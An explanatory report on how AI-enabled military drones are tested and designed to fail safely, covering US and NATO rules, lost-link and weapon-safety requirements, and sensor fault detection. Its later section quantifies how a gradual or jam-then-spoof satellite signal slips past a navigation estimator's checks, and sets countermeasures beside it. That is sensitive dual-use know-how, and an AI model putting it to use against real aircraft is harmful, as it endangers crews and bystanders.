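# Testing and Fail-Safe Design of AI-Enabled Military Drones

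## The parts of an AI-enabled drone and the stages of military testing

A drone, or uncrewed aircraft, flies with no pilot on board. Armed forces use drones to watch, carry supplies, jam radios and attack. They range from battery-powered quadcopters that a soldier can hold in one hand to jets that weigh several tonnes. For most of their history, a person on the ground steered them by radio, or simple software flew them along a planned route. In an AI-enabled drone, learned models or complex decision software do part of the sensing, navigation or decision-making.

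An AI-enabled drone still depends on sensors, a power supply, a radio and motors. Any of these can fail, and so can the AI, often when nobody can help. Designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do after each kind of failure, and testers have to check whether it does so. Most of the public documents on this work come from the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025.

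### From a sensor reading to the motors

Suppose a gust tips a small quadcopter to the right as it flies towards a line of trees. Military manufacturers seldom publish how their aircraft respond internally, but the documentation of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, describes a typical sequence of steps.

The inertial measurement unit, a chip with gyroscopes and accelerometers, detects the roll. Most PX4 drivers sample this chip 1,000 times a second and publish a combined reading 250 times a second. These readings go to the state estimator, software that combines data from several sensors into one estimate of position, speed and attitude (the aircraft's orientation). It needs several sensors because gyroscopes drift, a barometer gives only height, and satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is the American system) gives position but, with a single antenna, not tilt.

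A controller then compares the estimate with a setpoint, or target value, and outputs a correction. The position controller, for example, calculates the tilt and thrust needed to move the aircraft from its estimated position to the desired one. A mixer converts these into a command for each motor, accounting for the airframe's layout and staying within set limits. The motors change speed and the quadcopter levels out. All of this software is conventional code that engineers wrote line by line.

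The drone uses AI to avoid the trees. In the two-computer layout that PX4 describes, the flight controller runs the ordinary flight code while a separate companion computer handles computer vision. A recognition model on the companion computer picks out the trees in the camera image. Engineers trained this model on example images instead of writing rules for what a tree looks like. Planning software, which may be learned or may consist of hand-written rules, combines the model's output with the state estimate, chooses a path around the trees and sends a new setpoint to the flight controller. The flight controller then follows the setpoint and keeps the aircraft upright, using conventional code that is simpler and runs much faster than the AI. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, and in that time the inertial unit publishes about eight readings.

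Dividing the work between a flight controller and a companion computer helps when something breaks. If the recognition model freezes, the flight controller can still hold the aircraft level and start a prepared manoeuvre. But the two computers are not fully independent. Radio traffic with the ground station usually passes through the companion computer, so a crash there can disable the recognition model and cut off the operator. The flight controller's software modules share one memory space, so a fault in one can in principle corrupt another. The battery powers both computers, the radio and the motors. A small drone can therefore have many kinds of common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts.

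Even a dead motor may be hard to detect. The simplest wiring only carries commands to the motor's speed controller, so the flight code has to infer the failure from how the aircraft moves. With a two-way data bus, the controller can send a report back.

Larger drones have different hardware, often with several flight computers and a turbine in place of electric motors, but they process information in much the same steps. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that delay, noise or miscalibration at one step can escalate through the later steps, and that a complete system can fail even when every component works on its own. For example, a recognition model that scored well on stored images may do badly when the images come from a vibrating camera and arrive late.

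### Automatic, autonomous and AI-enabled

An automatic system carries out a fixed response to a fixed condition, as a thermostat does. A drone that climbs to 50 metres and flies home whenever it loses radio contact is behaving automatically. A system has some autonomy when people give it a task and leave it to work out how to do it, such as reaching a map position by whatever route it finds clear. AI is one way to achieve this. The Pentagon uses the term to cover complex hand-written rules as well as machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, so an autonomous drone need not contain a learned model. A drone can also be AI-enabled but hardly autonomous, for example if it uses a learned model to stabilise its video while a person flies the whole route.

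These boundaries have never been firm. Britain's military doctrine centre, DCDC (2015), complained of "widely differing definitions" of autonomous and automated even within the United Kingdom, in a note that dates from 2010 and has since been archived. Pentagon policy defines an "autonomous weapon system" more narrowly, as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Many AI-enabled drones fall outside that definition because they only navigate or observe, or because a person picks the target.

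Writers on autonomy also classify systems by the human's role. A human "in the loop" must approve each decision. A human "on the loop" supervises and steps in when something looks wrong. A human "out of the loop" neither approves decisions nor supervises. A drone can move through all three categories in a single flight, possibly without anyone intending it. For example, if jamming drowns out the radio signal between a supervised drone and its operator, the drone becomes unsupervised within seconds.

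### Fail-safe, fail-operational and degraded mode

A system is fail-safe if a failure puts it in a state that its designers chose in advance because it does the least harm. A gas heater that shuts its valve when the flame goes out is fail-safe because the room gets cold but does not fill with gas. A fail-operational system can continue its task after a failure, as a laptop does when someone unplugs it and the battery takes over. A degraded mode is a reduced way of operating that a system enters when it loses something it depends on. Many cars have one for engine faults, which lets the driver reach a garage at low speed.

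The glossary of the Department of Defense guidebook defines none of these terms, so a buyer who reads that a drone is "fail-safe" still has to ask what it will do when something fails. The guidebook gives the example of a driverless vehicle that meets a construction crew, pulls over, stops, and calls a remote operator to guide it through. A drone in flight cannot pull over and wait like this. A quadcopter can hover only while its battery lasts, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up. The least harmful response is nearly always another manoeuvre, such as a return, a descent or a controlled crash in an empty field, and the drone needs working parts to carry it out.

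### What the pilot used to do

When an airspeed indicator sticks in a crewed aircraft, a good pilot notices that the reading doesn't match the engine noise and the horizon. The pilot stops trusting the instrument, flies by power setting and pitch angle, warns air traffic control and looks for somewhere to land. Much of this response comes from the pilot's training rather than the aircraft. If there is no pilot, an engineer has to design every step in advance: a check that detects the faulty sensor, a rule for what to trust instead, and an action to follow. A tester then has to cause the fault and see whether the steps work in that order.

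The Department of Defense guidebook says this shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester, and calls transferring years of operator experience into software a massive undertaking. Participants in a 2022 Pentagon workshop on testing autonomous systems ranked safety as their most critical challenge. Learned components make safety harder to establish, because engineers cannot tell from inspecting a trained model how it will respond to an untested input.

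Trained people are not a perfect standard either. According to the same guidebook, accidents with highly trained operators kill several people and destroy millions of dollars' worth of American military equipment every year. Software does not tire and can react to a gust in milliseconds, but it has no prepared response to a failure that nobody foresaw, while a pilot might improvise one.

A remote operator provides only part of what an onboard pilot did. The operator sees only what the radio link delivers, with some delay, and may be watching several aircraft. Testers therefore have to include the case in which the design relies on the operator to intervene but the operator fails to do so.

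### The stages of testing

Testing runs from computer models to aircraft in daily use. The following division of labour is the American one.

| Stage | What happens | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Flight software controls a modelled aircraft in a modelled world | The manufacturer, then government testers |
| Ground test | Real computers, sensors and motors run on a bench or on a tethered aircraft | The manufacturer and government developmental testers |
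| Developmental flight test | Engineers fly the aircraft on a test range to find and correct faults | The manufacturer and government developmental testers |
| Operational test | Military users operate the aircraft in realistic conditions | The operational test organisation of the army, navy or air force |
| Monitoring in service | Staff collect data from fielded aircraft and look for changes in performance | The programme office, with support from the test organisations |

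Simulation comes first because a simulated crash damages no hardware. PX4 includes a layer that lets the real flight code run on a desktop computer, so a developer can switch off a simulated GNSS receiver hundreds of times in an afternoon. Bench and flight tests then begin to reveal effects that the modellers left out, such as heat, vibration or a radio that disturbs the compass.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes developmental testing as providing feedback on the design before initial production or deployment. Operational testing, traditionally done with aircraft from the first small production batch, checks whether the system is effective in realistic conditions and suitable for use. A drone that meets every engineering specification may still fail an operational test if, for example, soldiers with cold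 hands cannot change its battery.

For AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) also requires operational testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The set must include examples unlike the training data, since a model can do very well on familiar images and badly on new ones. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error for a reward, until test procedures mature. This is a considerable gap because reinforcement learning is a common way to produce software that chooses manoeuvres.

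The same manual calls for test organisations to support monitoring after fielding, including automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode. They must also watch for data drift, a gradual change in what the sensors detect. Drift occurs, for example, when a recognition model trained on summer landscapes is used as winter sets in and snow begins to fall.

The stages overlap in practice. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020) treated them as one continuum with shared data, but still required a separate operational test before full production of major systems. Software updates increase the overlap. When new code arrives weekly or even daily, a drone that has finished its operational test may be back in developmental testing within days.

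The Pentagon's central test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the testing was adequate, but does not run the tests itself. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 in May 2025, though the number had recovered to 45 by that September. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some programmes had finished testing or ended. The GAO auditors who produced the figures reported a risk, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon getting through. Staff did tell them of gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, including jamming, which matters a good deal for drones.

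### Three classes of drone

The Pentagon divides drones by size to decide who manages them. According to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026), its new drone office takes charge of small drones and the effort to mass-produce cheap ones, while the individual services keep large aircraft. The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV* puts the boundary at about 1,300 pounds (590 kilograms). How reliable a drone has to be depends less on its weight than on how much is lost when it fails.

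If seven in ten cheap, single-use attack drones reach their target, a unit that launches three has a 97 per cent chance that at least one arrives (1 − 0.3³). Buying two more drones may well be cheaper than making one drone that reliable. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but a jammer that stops one drone of a given type will probably stop all three. Some kinds of failure are also unacceptable even in a cheap drone. A drone that carries explosives must almost never detonate beside the people who launch it, even if it often misses its target.

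A reconnaissance drone has to return from each flight. With a 1 per cent chance of loss per flight, its chance of surviving 100 flights is only 37 per cent; at 0.1 per cent, it is 90 per cent. A loss rate that would matter little in a one-way drone would soon leave a reconnaissance unit without aircraft. This class includes the MQ-9A Reaper, a large American drone that circles for long periods to gather intelligence, and much smaller reusable quadcopters. For these drones, being able to return in a degraded mode is worth extra weight and money.

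A failure in a jet-powered combat drone can do more harm to other people than one in a small quadcopter. The US Air Force is developing its Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the RAF expects machine learning to move its own uncrewed fleet towards similar aircraft. A 3,000-kilogram jet flying at 250 metres a second has roughly 400,000 times the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram quadcopter at 15 metres a second. Cutting the engine is a poor fail-safe over a town, or in formation with a human pilot a few hundred metres away. Such an aircraft needs fail-operational flight controls, which keep working after a fault, at least for long enough to leave the formation and reach open ground or a runway.

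The classes may eventually share software. In Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, Colonel John Cummings, a division head at Air Combat Command, suggests that many programmes would benefit from the combat drones' autonomy architecture, and says tanker and transport aircraft are among the types being considered. The Reaper's successor may also use it. Reuse would spread the cost of testing over more aircraft, but an undetected flaw in the shared code could affect several fleets at once.

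## What a military drone is required to do when it fails

The rules for how a military drone must behave after a failure are spread across several documents. An American design team works from a Pentagon directive on the use of force, a guide to the safety of uncrewed systems and a general standard for ranking hazards. A team that wants its aircraft to share airspace with other traffic in NATO countries must also meet the alliance's airworthiness standards. The directive mainly covers weapons, while the NATO standards mainly cover flying.

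### Breaking off an attack

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, binds the American armed forces. Its requirements, described here as they stood before the 2026 revision, cover both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

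Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack a specific missile launcher, inside an area four kilometres wide and within the next 20 minutes. A headwind slows the drone, and time runs out before it arrives. It must now request more time from the operator or end the attack. If a jammer has cut the radio link, it must end the attack. The directive does not specify where the drone should fly next.

The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions, along with feedback on the system's status. One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, adds the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". These requirements cover the design of the weapon and its controls, but they don't guarantee a working radio link, without which a deactivation procedure is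 of little use to a remote operator.

The definition of failure is broad, covering any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality". The listed causes include coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A drone that attacks a decoy has therefore failed, even if all its parts work perfectly. This breadth is sensible for testing, because a team that looked only for broken parts would miss many of the ways an enemy can make a drone go wrong.

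Designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the directive's glossary defines "minimise" unusually, as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the aims of the mission. It "does not mean" the lowest possible level of risk, which a commander could reach by never engaging a target. A weapon needs some qualification of this kind, but the requirement then depends on what counts as "acceptable", and the directive gives no figure. Instead, it makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

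The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. It would not apply, for example, if a reconnaissance drone's recognition model failed and the drone flew into a school. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. On a plain reading, these include an attack drone that a pilot steers through its camera all the way to the target. If software takes over for the last few seconds of the approach, the directive does apply, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes terminal guidance.

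### Safe states, chosen in advance

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) covers what the vehicle itself should do, whether or not it carries a weapon. Its 36 precepts for uncrewed systems on land, at sea and in the air are advisory. A programme can depart from one if it records its engineering reasons and the official who accepts the risk approves.

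The most important precept after a failure is that the system should move to a "preconfigured safe state and mode". A safe state is one that poses "an acceptable level of risk for the operational mode and environment", so an armed weapon is unsafe in a lorry but counts as safe during an attack. Because a safe condition can become unsafe within minutes during a mission, designers need to specify a safe state for each phase.

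A safe state chosen in advance can still be a bad one. In one of the guide's examples, the steering cable of an uncrewed boat snaps and the boat enters its preset safe state, spinning in circles until the fuel runs out. A remote shut-off switch might have worked better. In an example with a better preset response, an aircraft loses propulsion and tries to glide to a safe waypoint that its planners picked before take-off.

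The guide recommends a timer for handling a lost radio link. If the link is unexpectedly silent for longer than a set period, the drone goes to its safe state and the control unit immediately alerts the operator. The drone should be able to tell an unexpected silence from a planned one, such as a stretch of the route where it was expected to be out of contact. It also needs return points in its navigation software because without them, according to the guide, it would keep flying until it was out of range.

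The guide gives less detail on power. It advises designers to plan for the loss or weakening of the power supply and to let the operator set alternative recovery points before or during the mission. The choice of recovery point should depend on whether the drone has enough fuel or battery charge to reach the original one, but the guide specifies no minimum reserve.

To guard against corrupted data, a drone should store data that matters to safety in more than one area of memory and compare the copies before using them. If it receives an invalid command, it should reject it, report the problem and fall back on a response chosen beforehand, which may be to do nothing. Software that matters to safety should also be physically and functionally separate from the rest. The two-computer layout that PX4 describes partly meets this guideline, because it keeps image recognition off the flight controller.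 The shared memory inside the flight controller is harder to reconcile with it.

The system should have an abort function that puts it into a safe state. The guide recommends keeping the operator's abort control separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command pathway. Otherwise a single fault could both cause dangerous behaviour and disable the control meant to stop it. The operator should have this control "if appropriate and feasible", so designers could omit it from a drone too small to carry a second radio.

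### Keeping the weapon from firing

An armed drone has a second set of possible failures, and the Department of Defense's precepts for these are much stricter. Power should not reach the firing circuit until somebody intends to fire, so that an electrical short earlier in the flight cannot set the weapon off. Arming and firing should each require a separate message, produced by a separate action, and the weapon should respond only if the two arrive in the right order. At least one of the messages has to come from outside the launching aircraft, so a drone that loses its link before that message arrives cannot complete the sequence.

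The AI should have no way to override the safety features that prevent the explosive from arming, even if a recognition model contributes to the decision to fire. Other precepts allow some autonomy in choosing targets by letting software fire according to criteria that a human operator has set or checked, and engage targets that an authorised person has defined in advance.

A lost link is hard to handle when it interrupts a firing sequence. The guide describes a drone that has energised its weapons and received a command to fire just before it loses contact and turns for home. If contact returns, the drone and its weapons should go back to the planned or expected state. An old command might still count as valid, so the guide suggests limiting how long an undelivered message remains valid and giving safety-related commands an expiry time.

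A drone may also come back with a weapon that failed to release. The ground crew then has to approach the aircraft without knowing its condition for certain. The precepts call for a design that lets the crew make the weapon safe and verify that it is safe. Until they can verify this, they should treat the aircraft as dangerous.

### Ranking hazards and setting the rigour of software

American programmes use the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* to decide how much effort each hazard deserves, which these precepts do not settle. Engineers give each hazard a severity (catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible) and a probability, from frequent down to improbable. Revision E added a further probability level, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. A matrix then combines severity and probability into a level of risk. This ranking is part of an eight-element process that continues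 through the system's life (Gill, 2012).

A failure's risk level depends on where and how people use the drone. A quadcopter motor that fails over an empty test range would probably only break the quadcopter, but the same failure at the same rate over a crowded square could kill someone. A manufacturer therefore cannot assign motor failure one permanent risk level for every customer.

Software needs a different method, because engineers have failure statistics for motors and valves but rarely for new code. Briefing slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, list the steps. Engineers first determine how much control the software has over a hazard. They combine this with the hazard's severity to get a software criticality index, which sets the "level of rigor", the amount of analysis and testing the software must undergo. If the team completes those tasks successfully, it uses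 the results to reassess the risk. Otherwise, it assigns the hazard a risk level from a table.

A drone may use a recognition model to find a clear place to land. In one design, the drone descends wherever the model indicates, and nobody can intervene. In another, a separate laser rangefinder checks the ground and an operator confirms the choice. The worst outcome is the same in both designs, but the software has more control in the first and so requires more rigorous safety work. A team can therefore reduce the evidence required for a learned model by limiting what the model controls.

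The precepts guide states that using AI does not lower the rigour the standard requires, but also that learned behaviour is difficult to verify. Inspecting a trained model reveals little, so more of the evidence has to come from testing or from a separate safeguard that the team can examine in the usual way.

The standard also ranks the remedies. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a design change that reduces the risk, an added safety device, a warning, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. This order matters for an autonomous drone because a warning only helps if somebody receives it and can act on it.

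### NATO's requirements for emergencies

NATO divides its airworthiness standards by type and weight of aircraft, and *STANAG 4671* covers fixed-wing drones from 150 to 20,000 kilograms. The clauses below come from its first edition; the current version is *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019). Outside the alliance, Australia's defence aviation regulator recognises the third edition in DASA's *Section 4 Chapter 2*.

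NATO's *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2014) covers fixed-wing drones of up to 150 kilograms. It applies in full only to aircraft that could hit the ground with more than 66 joules of energy. Below that level, NATO does not expect a blow to kill an unprotected person. The threshold is low enough that a 2-kilogram aircraft passes it at about 8 metres a second. NATO's *Rotary Wing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2016) covers rotary-wing drones. NATO has also drafted a standard for light aircraft that take off and land vertically, which include most quadcopters, titled *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)*.

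NATO drew on British rules for both of its fixed-wing standards. Its sources for the heavier class include the Ministry of Defence's 2002 design and airworthiness requirements for uncrewed aircraft (Defence Standard 00-970 Part 9), and its sources for the lighter class include Defence Standard 00-56, on safety management.

Both standards require every drone to have an "emergency recovery capability". This can be a flight termination system, which ends the flight immediately, a procedure that reduces the danger to other people, or a combination of the two. It must work at every speed and height at which the aircraft flies, in the worst combination of weather and other conditions, and interference must not trigger it by accident. NATO gives three examples of an acceptable procedure for the heavier class: flying to a prepared site where nobody is likely to die, flying home to regain the radio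 link, and circling a set point.

If the link fails, the aircraft must try to re-establish it automatically, and the control station must alert the crew. The manufacturer must also agree a strategy with the certifying authority in case reconnection fails. In the heavier class, the aircraft should store its emergency route on board, and the control station should predict and display where the aircraft has probably gone. The crew can use that display to warn other traffic, but the prediction is reliable only if the aircraft is following the stored route.

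After an engine failure, an aircraft in either class must remain controllable until it reaches a forced-landing area. Its emergency electrical supply must last for a glide from its maximum altitude to sea level, plus the time the crew takes to notice the failure and react. This is one of the few rules that engineers can turn directly into a number. If an aircraft glides down from 6,000 metres at 3 metres a second and the crew takes a minute to notice the failure and react, the supply must last about 34 minutes.

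The requirement for a weak battery is less demanding, because the aircraft itself does not have to do anything. In the light class, NATO requires a warning at the control station when an electric aircraft needs immediate recovery, and a procedure for the crew in the flight manual. The manufacturer should set the warning threshold for the worst environmental conditions, because cold reduces what a battery can deliver. Warnings and procedures are the two weakest remedies on the American scale, and during jamming the warning may never reach the crew. An AI-enabled drone that is expected to lose its link needs an automatic response, which this clause does not require.

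The light standard also requires fault detection for any equipment that could have hazardous effects if it failed or gave misleading data. The suggested self-tests include a failure signal from the GPS receiver and a check for low voltage on the circuit boards. Tests like these find dead or faulty hardware, but a working receiver that is tracking a false signal could pass them.

Both standards leave out much of what makes an AI-enabled military drone difficult to certify. The standard for heavier aircraft excludes the carriage and release of weapons, deliberate interference with the control link, and flight in which the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. An aircraft with such features can still be certified for ordinary flight, including the journey to the combat area, if its special military modes are sufficiently separate when inactive. The certificate does not cover its operations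 in the combat area.

### Expected behaviour, failure by failure

The table combines these requirements. Several entries are advice rather than binding rules, and the NATO entries apply to fixed-wing aircraft seeking certification.

| Failure | Expected behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The radio link drops | Try to reconnect, then follow a stored plan such as returning, circling or flying to a prepared site; alert the operator | NATO, NATO (light class), Department of Defense precepts |
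| The engine stops | Remain controllable as far as a forced-landing area, using emergency electrical power | NATO, NATO (light class) |
| The battery runs low | Warn the operator, who recovers the aircraft immediately | NATO (light class) |
| A critical sensor fails or misleads | Detect and isolate the fault, and report it while the link works | NATO (light class) |
| Stored data or a command is corrupt | Compare copies before use; refuse invalid commands and report them | Department of Defense precepts |
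| The AI behaves dangerously | Let the operator abort by a route separate from the AI | Department of Defense precepts |
| An attack exceeds its limits | End it, or obtain operator input before continuing | Department of Defense directive |
| A weapon fails to release | Allow the ground crew to make it safe and confirm that it is safe | Department of Defense precepts |
| A critical failure prevents normal flight | End the flight, or follow an emergency procedure that protects people below | NATO, NATO (light class) |

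### Why no single state is safe

In most rows of the table, the drone ends up flying somewhere or coming down, and it endangers somebody wherever it goes. For example, a jammer might cut the link to an attack drone that is 15 kilometres beyond the front line with its warhead already armed.

If an armed drone loses its radio link, returning to its launch point saves the aircraft but brings a live warhead back to the people who launched it. They cannot check the warhead's condition by radio, and an enemy who tracks the drone may learn where they are. Landing at once keeps the warhead away from them, but it either gives the enemy an intact aircraft to study or leaves an explosive in a field where a farmer may find it. Circling gives the link time to recover and is often the best response in peacetime. Over a battlefield, it exposes the drone to enemy fire and puts it in the way of other aircraft,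 and the drone still has to come down when its battery runs out.

The rules diverge most clearly on self-destruction, which keeps the drone out of enemy hands but endangers anyone underneath. NATO does not accept totally destroying an aircraft in flight with explosives as a means of emergency recovery. The Department of Defense guide lists self-destruction among the actions an operator might command, provided that it leaves no unexploded ordnance and does not damage other uncrewed systems. The difference makes sense because NATO wrote its standard for aircraft that share the sky with civilian traffic and fly over people who have no part in the mission, while the American guide also has to cover capture by an enemy. A drone that trains over Germany and fights elsewhere may need different settings for the two places.

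The warhead further limits the options. If the drone can disconnect the firing circuit and return the fuze to its unarmed position, flying home becomes much less dangerous. If the fuze cannot be disarmed, home may be the worst place to send the drone, and planners need to designate a disposal area instead. The drone therefore has to determine the state of its weapon before it selects a route, and a faulty sensor in the weapon could cause it to select the wrong one.

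Under the American precepts, the response depends on where the drone is, what damage it has suffered, what kind of operation it is flying and what the operator last ordered. This is more sensible than one fixed rule, but it gives planners more to get wrong before take-off and testers much more to check. The nine failures in the table, combined with four phases of flight and two weapon states, already give 72 cases. A few of these are impossible, but for each of the others, someone has to choose a response and someone else has to test whether the drone carries it out.

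## Detecting a failed navigation or flight sensor and flying without it

Most of the failure responses that the rules call for depend on working sensors. To fly home after losing its radio link, a drone needs its position, heading and altitude. A winged drone also needs its airspeed, because below a certain speed its wings stall and stop producing enough lift. When one of these readings goes wrong, the software has to detect the error, stop using the reading and get the same information from another source.

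### How the sensors fail

A sensor can stop sending data, repeat an old value, drift slowly from the correct value, or report a false value that looks reasonable. Software can detect missing data with a timer. A false value that looks reasonable is much harder to detect, and an enemy can try to produce one by spoofing, which means replacing a real satellite signal with an imitation.

| Sensor | Common failures | What the aircraft loses |
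|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation receiver | Jamming silences it; spoofing gives it a plausible but wrong position | Position and speed over the ground |
| Inertial unit | Small constant errors build up into drift; a damaged chip goes silent or freezes | Attitude, and the ability to bridge gaps in other data |
| Compass | Nearby steel or the current in a power cable distorts the magnetic field | Heading |
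| Airspeed probe | Water, ice or an insect blocks the tube, so the reading freezes or changes with height | Its safety margin above the stall |
| Altimeter | Changing weather shifts a barometer's reading; a laser may misread a wet surface | Height, and the right moment to land |

Losing the inertial unit is the most serious of these failures for a quadcopter, which must measure and correct its tilt many times a second to avoid tumbling. A false compass reading can make a quadcopter fly in circles even when its satellite position is accurate. If the wind pushes a hovering quadcopter north, the flight controller tries to tilt it south to bring it back. If the heading is wrong by 90 degrees, the aircraft moves east or west instead. The controller then tries to correct the new position error and again sends the aircraft in the wrong direction.

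### Timers, limits and votes

The simplest checks look at one sensor at a time. A timer detects when a receiver has stopped sending data. Repeated values often reveal a frozen sensor, because real measurements jitter slightly. A gyroscope that gives exactly the same reading 50 times in a row is probably broken. Limits catch impossible readings, such as a satellite position that moves 500 metres in a fifth of a second, which would mean the drone was flying at 2,500 metres a second.

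A value can pass all these checks and still be wrong, which is why larger drones carry duplicate sensors. If three barometers read 120, 121 and 164 metres, the software can use the middle value and ignore the barometer reading 164. If there are only two barometers, the software can detect that they disagree but can't identify the faulty one without another source, such as a height calculated from other sensors.

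On suitable hardware, PX4 and ArduPilot, another widely used open-source autopilot, run several copies of the state estimator at once, each using a different inertial unit or compass. They switch to a healthier copy if the estimates from the one in use start to diverge from its sensor readings.

Voting only works if the sensors fail independently. Three satellite receivers on the same wing will all pick up the same false signal and report the same false position.

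### Testing a reading against a prediction

The state estimator offers a further check because it predicts each reading before it arrives. If the drone was at a certain point a fifth of a second ago, flying east at 20 metres a second, the next satellite position should be about 4 metres further east. The estimator compares the prediction with the reading and calculates a score:

d² = ν²/S

Here ν is the difference between the reading and the prediction, and S is the variance expected in that difference from errors in both. Suppose the prediction has a typical error (standard deviation) of 4 metres and the sensor has one of 3 metres. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so S = 4² + 3² = 25.

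If the errors follow a normal distribution, 99 per cent of healthy readings will score below 6.63. In this example, that means any reading within about 12.9 metres of the prediction passes. A sudden 30-metre jump scores 900/25 = 36, and the estimator rejects it.

When a reading passes, the estimator moves its position estimate part of the way towards that reading. The fraction of the distance it moves is called the gain, which here is 16/25 = 0.64. The gain is higher when the prediction is less certain.

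A 99 per cent limit also rejects one healthy reading in a hundred. At five readings a second, that is one false alarm every 20 seconds, so software normally discards a single outlier and declares the sensor faulty only if the rejections continue. Designers can also loosen the limit. PX4's default for satellite positions is five standard deviations, or a score of 25. This would still reject the 30-metre jump but accept one of 24 metres.

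### How a false signal gets through

The test is weaker against a false position that moves gradually. If a spoofer starts at the drone's true position and shifts the signal by 5 metres with every update, the first difference is 5 metres. The estimator corrects 64 per cent of it, leaving 1.8 metres, and the next shift raises the difference to 6.8 metres. The differences level off at 5/0.64, or about 7.8 metres, which gives a score of 2.4. With one update a second, the drone's estimated position will be about 600 metres wrong after two minutes, and no reading will have come near the limit.

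This calculation leaves out random noise, which would push some readings over 6.63. The spoofer can allow for that by moving the signal more slowly.

One countermeasure is to average the differences over time, because healthy errors fall on both sides of zero while a steady drift shifts the differences in one direction. Over ten updates, the average of healthy differences should typically be within about 1.6 metres of zero, so an average of 7.8 metres would stand out. But if the spoofer shifts the signal by only 1 metre per update, the average difference is also about 1.6 metres, and the software might need 100 updates to detect the drift reliably, by which time the position is 100 metres out.

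Jamming before spoofing also helps the attacker. While the receiver is jammed, the prediction becomes less certain and S grows. If the typical prediction error has risen to 20 metres by the time the false signal starts, S is 409, and the same 30-metre jump scores only 2.2. The estimator accepts the signal, and because the gain is now close to 1, the estimated position moves almost all the way to the false one. A stricter limit would not solve this, since it would also stop the estimator from accepting a genuine signal after a long gap.

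The better defence is a sensor that the false signal cannot affect, such as accelerometers, an airspeed probe or a camera. Each can show that the aircraft has not moved the way the satellite receiver indicates.

### Navigating without satellites

The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) describes how Watchkeeper, a British Army reconnaissance drone with an 11-metre wingspan and a maximum weight of 500 kilograms, navigates when its sensors fail. The drone carries two combined satellite and inertial units. If both fail, or if jamming denies it GPS, it calculates its position from the distance and bearing of its radio link to the ground. If the link also fails, it uses dead reckoning, working forward from its last good position with the inertial sensors.

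The radio method gives a real position fix, but its accuracy falls with distance. A half-degree bearing error puts the estimated position about 440 metres off at a range of 50 kilometres. The method also needs the radio link, which an enemy may be jamming along with the satellite signal.

Inertial dead reckoning needs no outside signal, but its errors grow quickly because the software adds up accelerations to get speed, and speeds to get position. A constant acceleration error b causes a position error of ½bt² after time t. An error of one-thousandth of gravity, plausible for a small cheap sensor, causes about 18 metres of error after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Gyroscope errors are worse over longer periods. They tilt the estimated horizon, so the software counts part of gravity as forward acceleration, and the position error grows with the cube of time. A gyroscope that drifts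 by 10 degrees an hour adds about 17 metres of error in one minute and 17 kilometres in ten minutes.

A winged drone can do much better by combining its airspeed and compass heading. The error then grows in proportion to time, mostly because the wind is uncertain. If the wind estimate is wrong by 5 metres a second, the drone will be 3 kilometres off after ten minutes.

None of these forms of dead reckoning can correct itself. For that, the drone has to compare something it measures with a map:

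- Visual matching compares the camera's view with stored aerial images. It can give an accurate fix over roads and buildings, but it struggles over open sea, fresh snow or cloud. A camera can also track how the ground moves from one picture to the next, which needs no map but builds up error with distance.
- Terrain matching subtracts the height above the ground, measured by radar or laser, from the height above sea level. The result is a profile of the land below, which the software looks for in an elevation map. It works in the dark but gives little information over flat country.
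- Magnetic navigation looks for small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field, caused by the rocks below. They are hard to jam and exist over sea as well as land. They are also very faint compared with the main field, and the aircraft's own wiring and metal can hide them.

In 2025 the Australian company Q-CTRL published flight trials of magnetic navigation at heights of up to 19,000 feet (5,800 metres). The best final position error was 22 metres, or 0.006 per cent of the distance flown, which implies a flight of roughly 370 kilometres. In all the airborne trials, the error was at least 11 times smaller than that of a high-grade inertial system with a separate measurement of speed.

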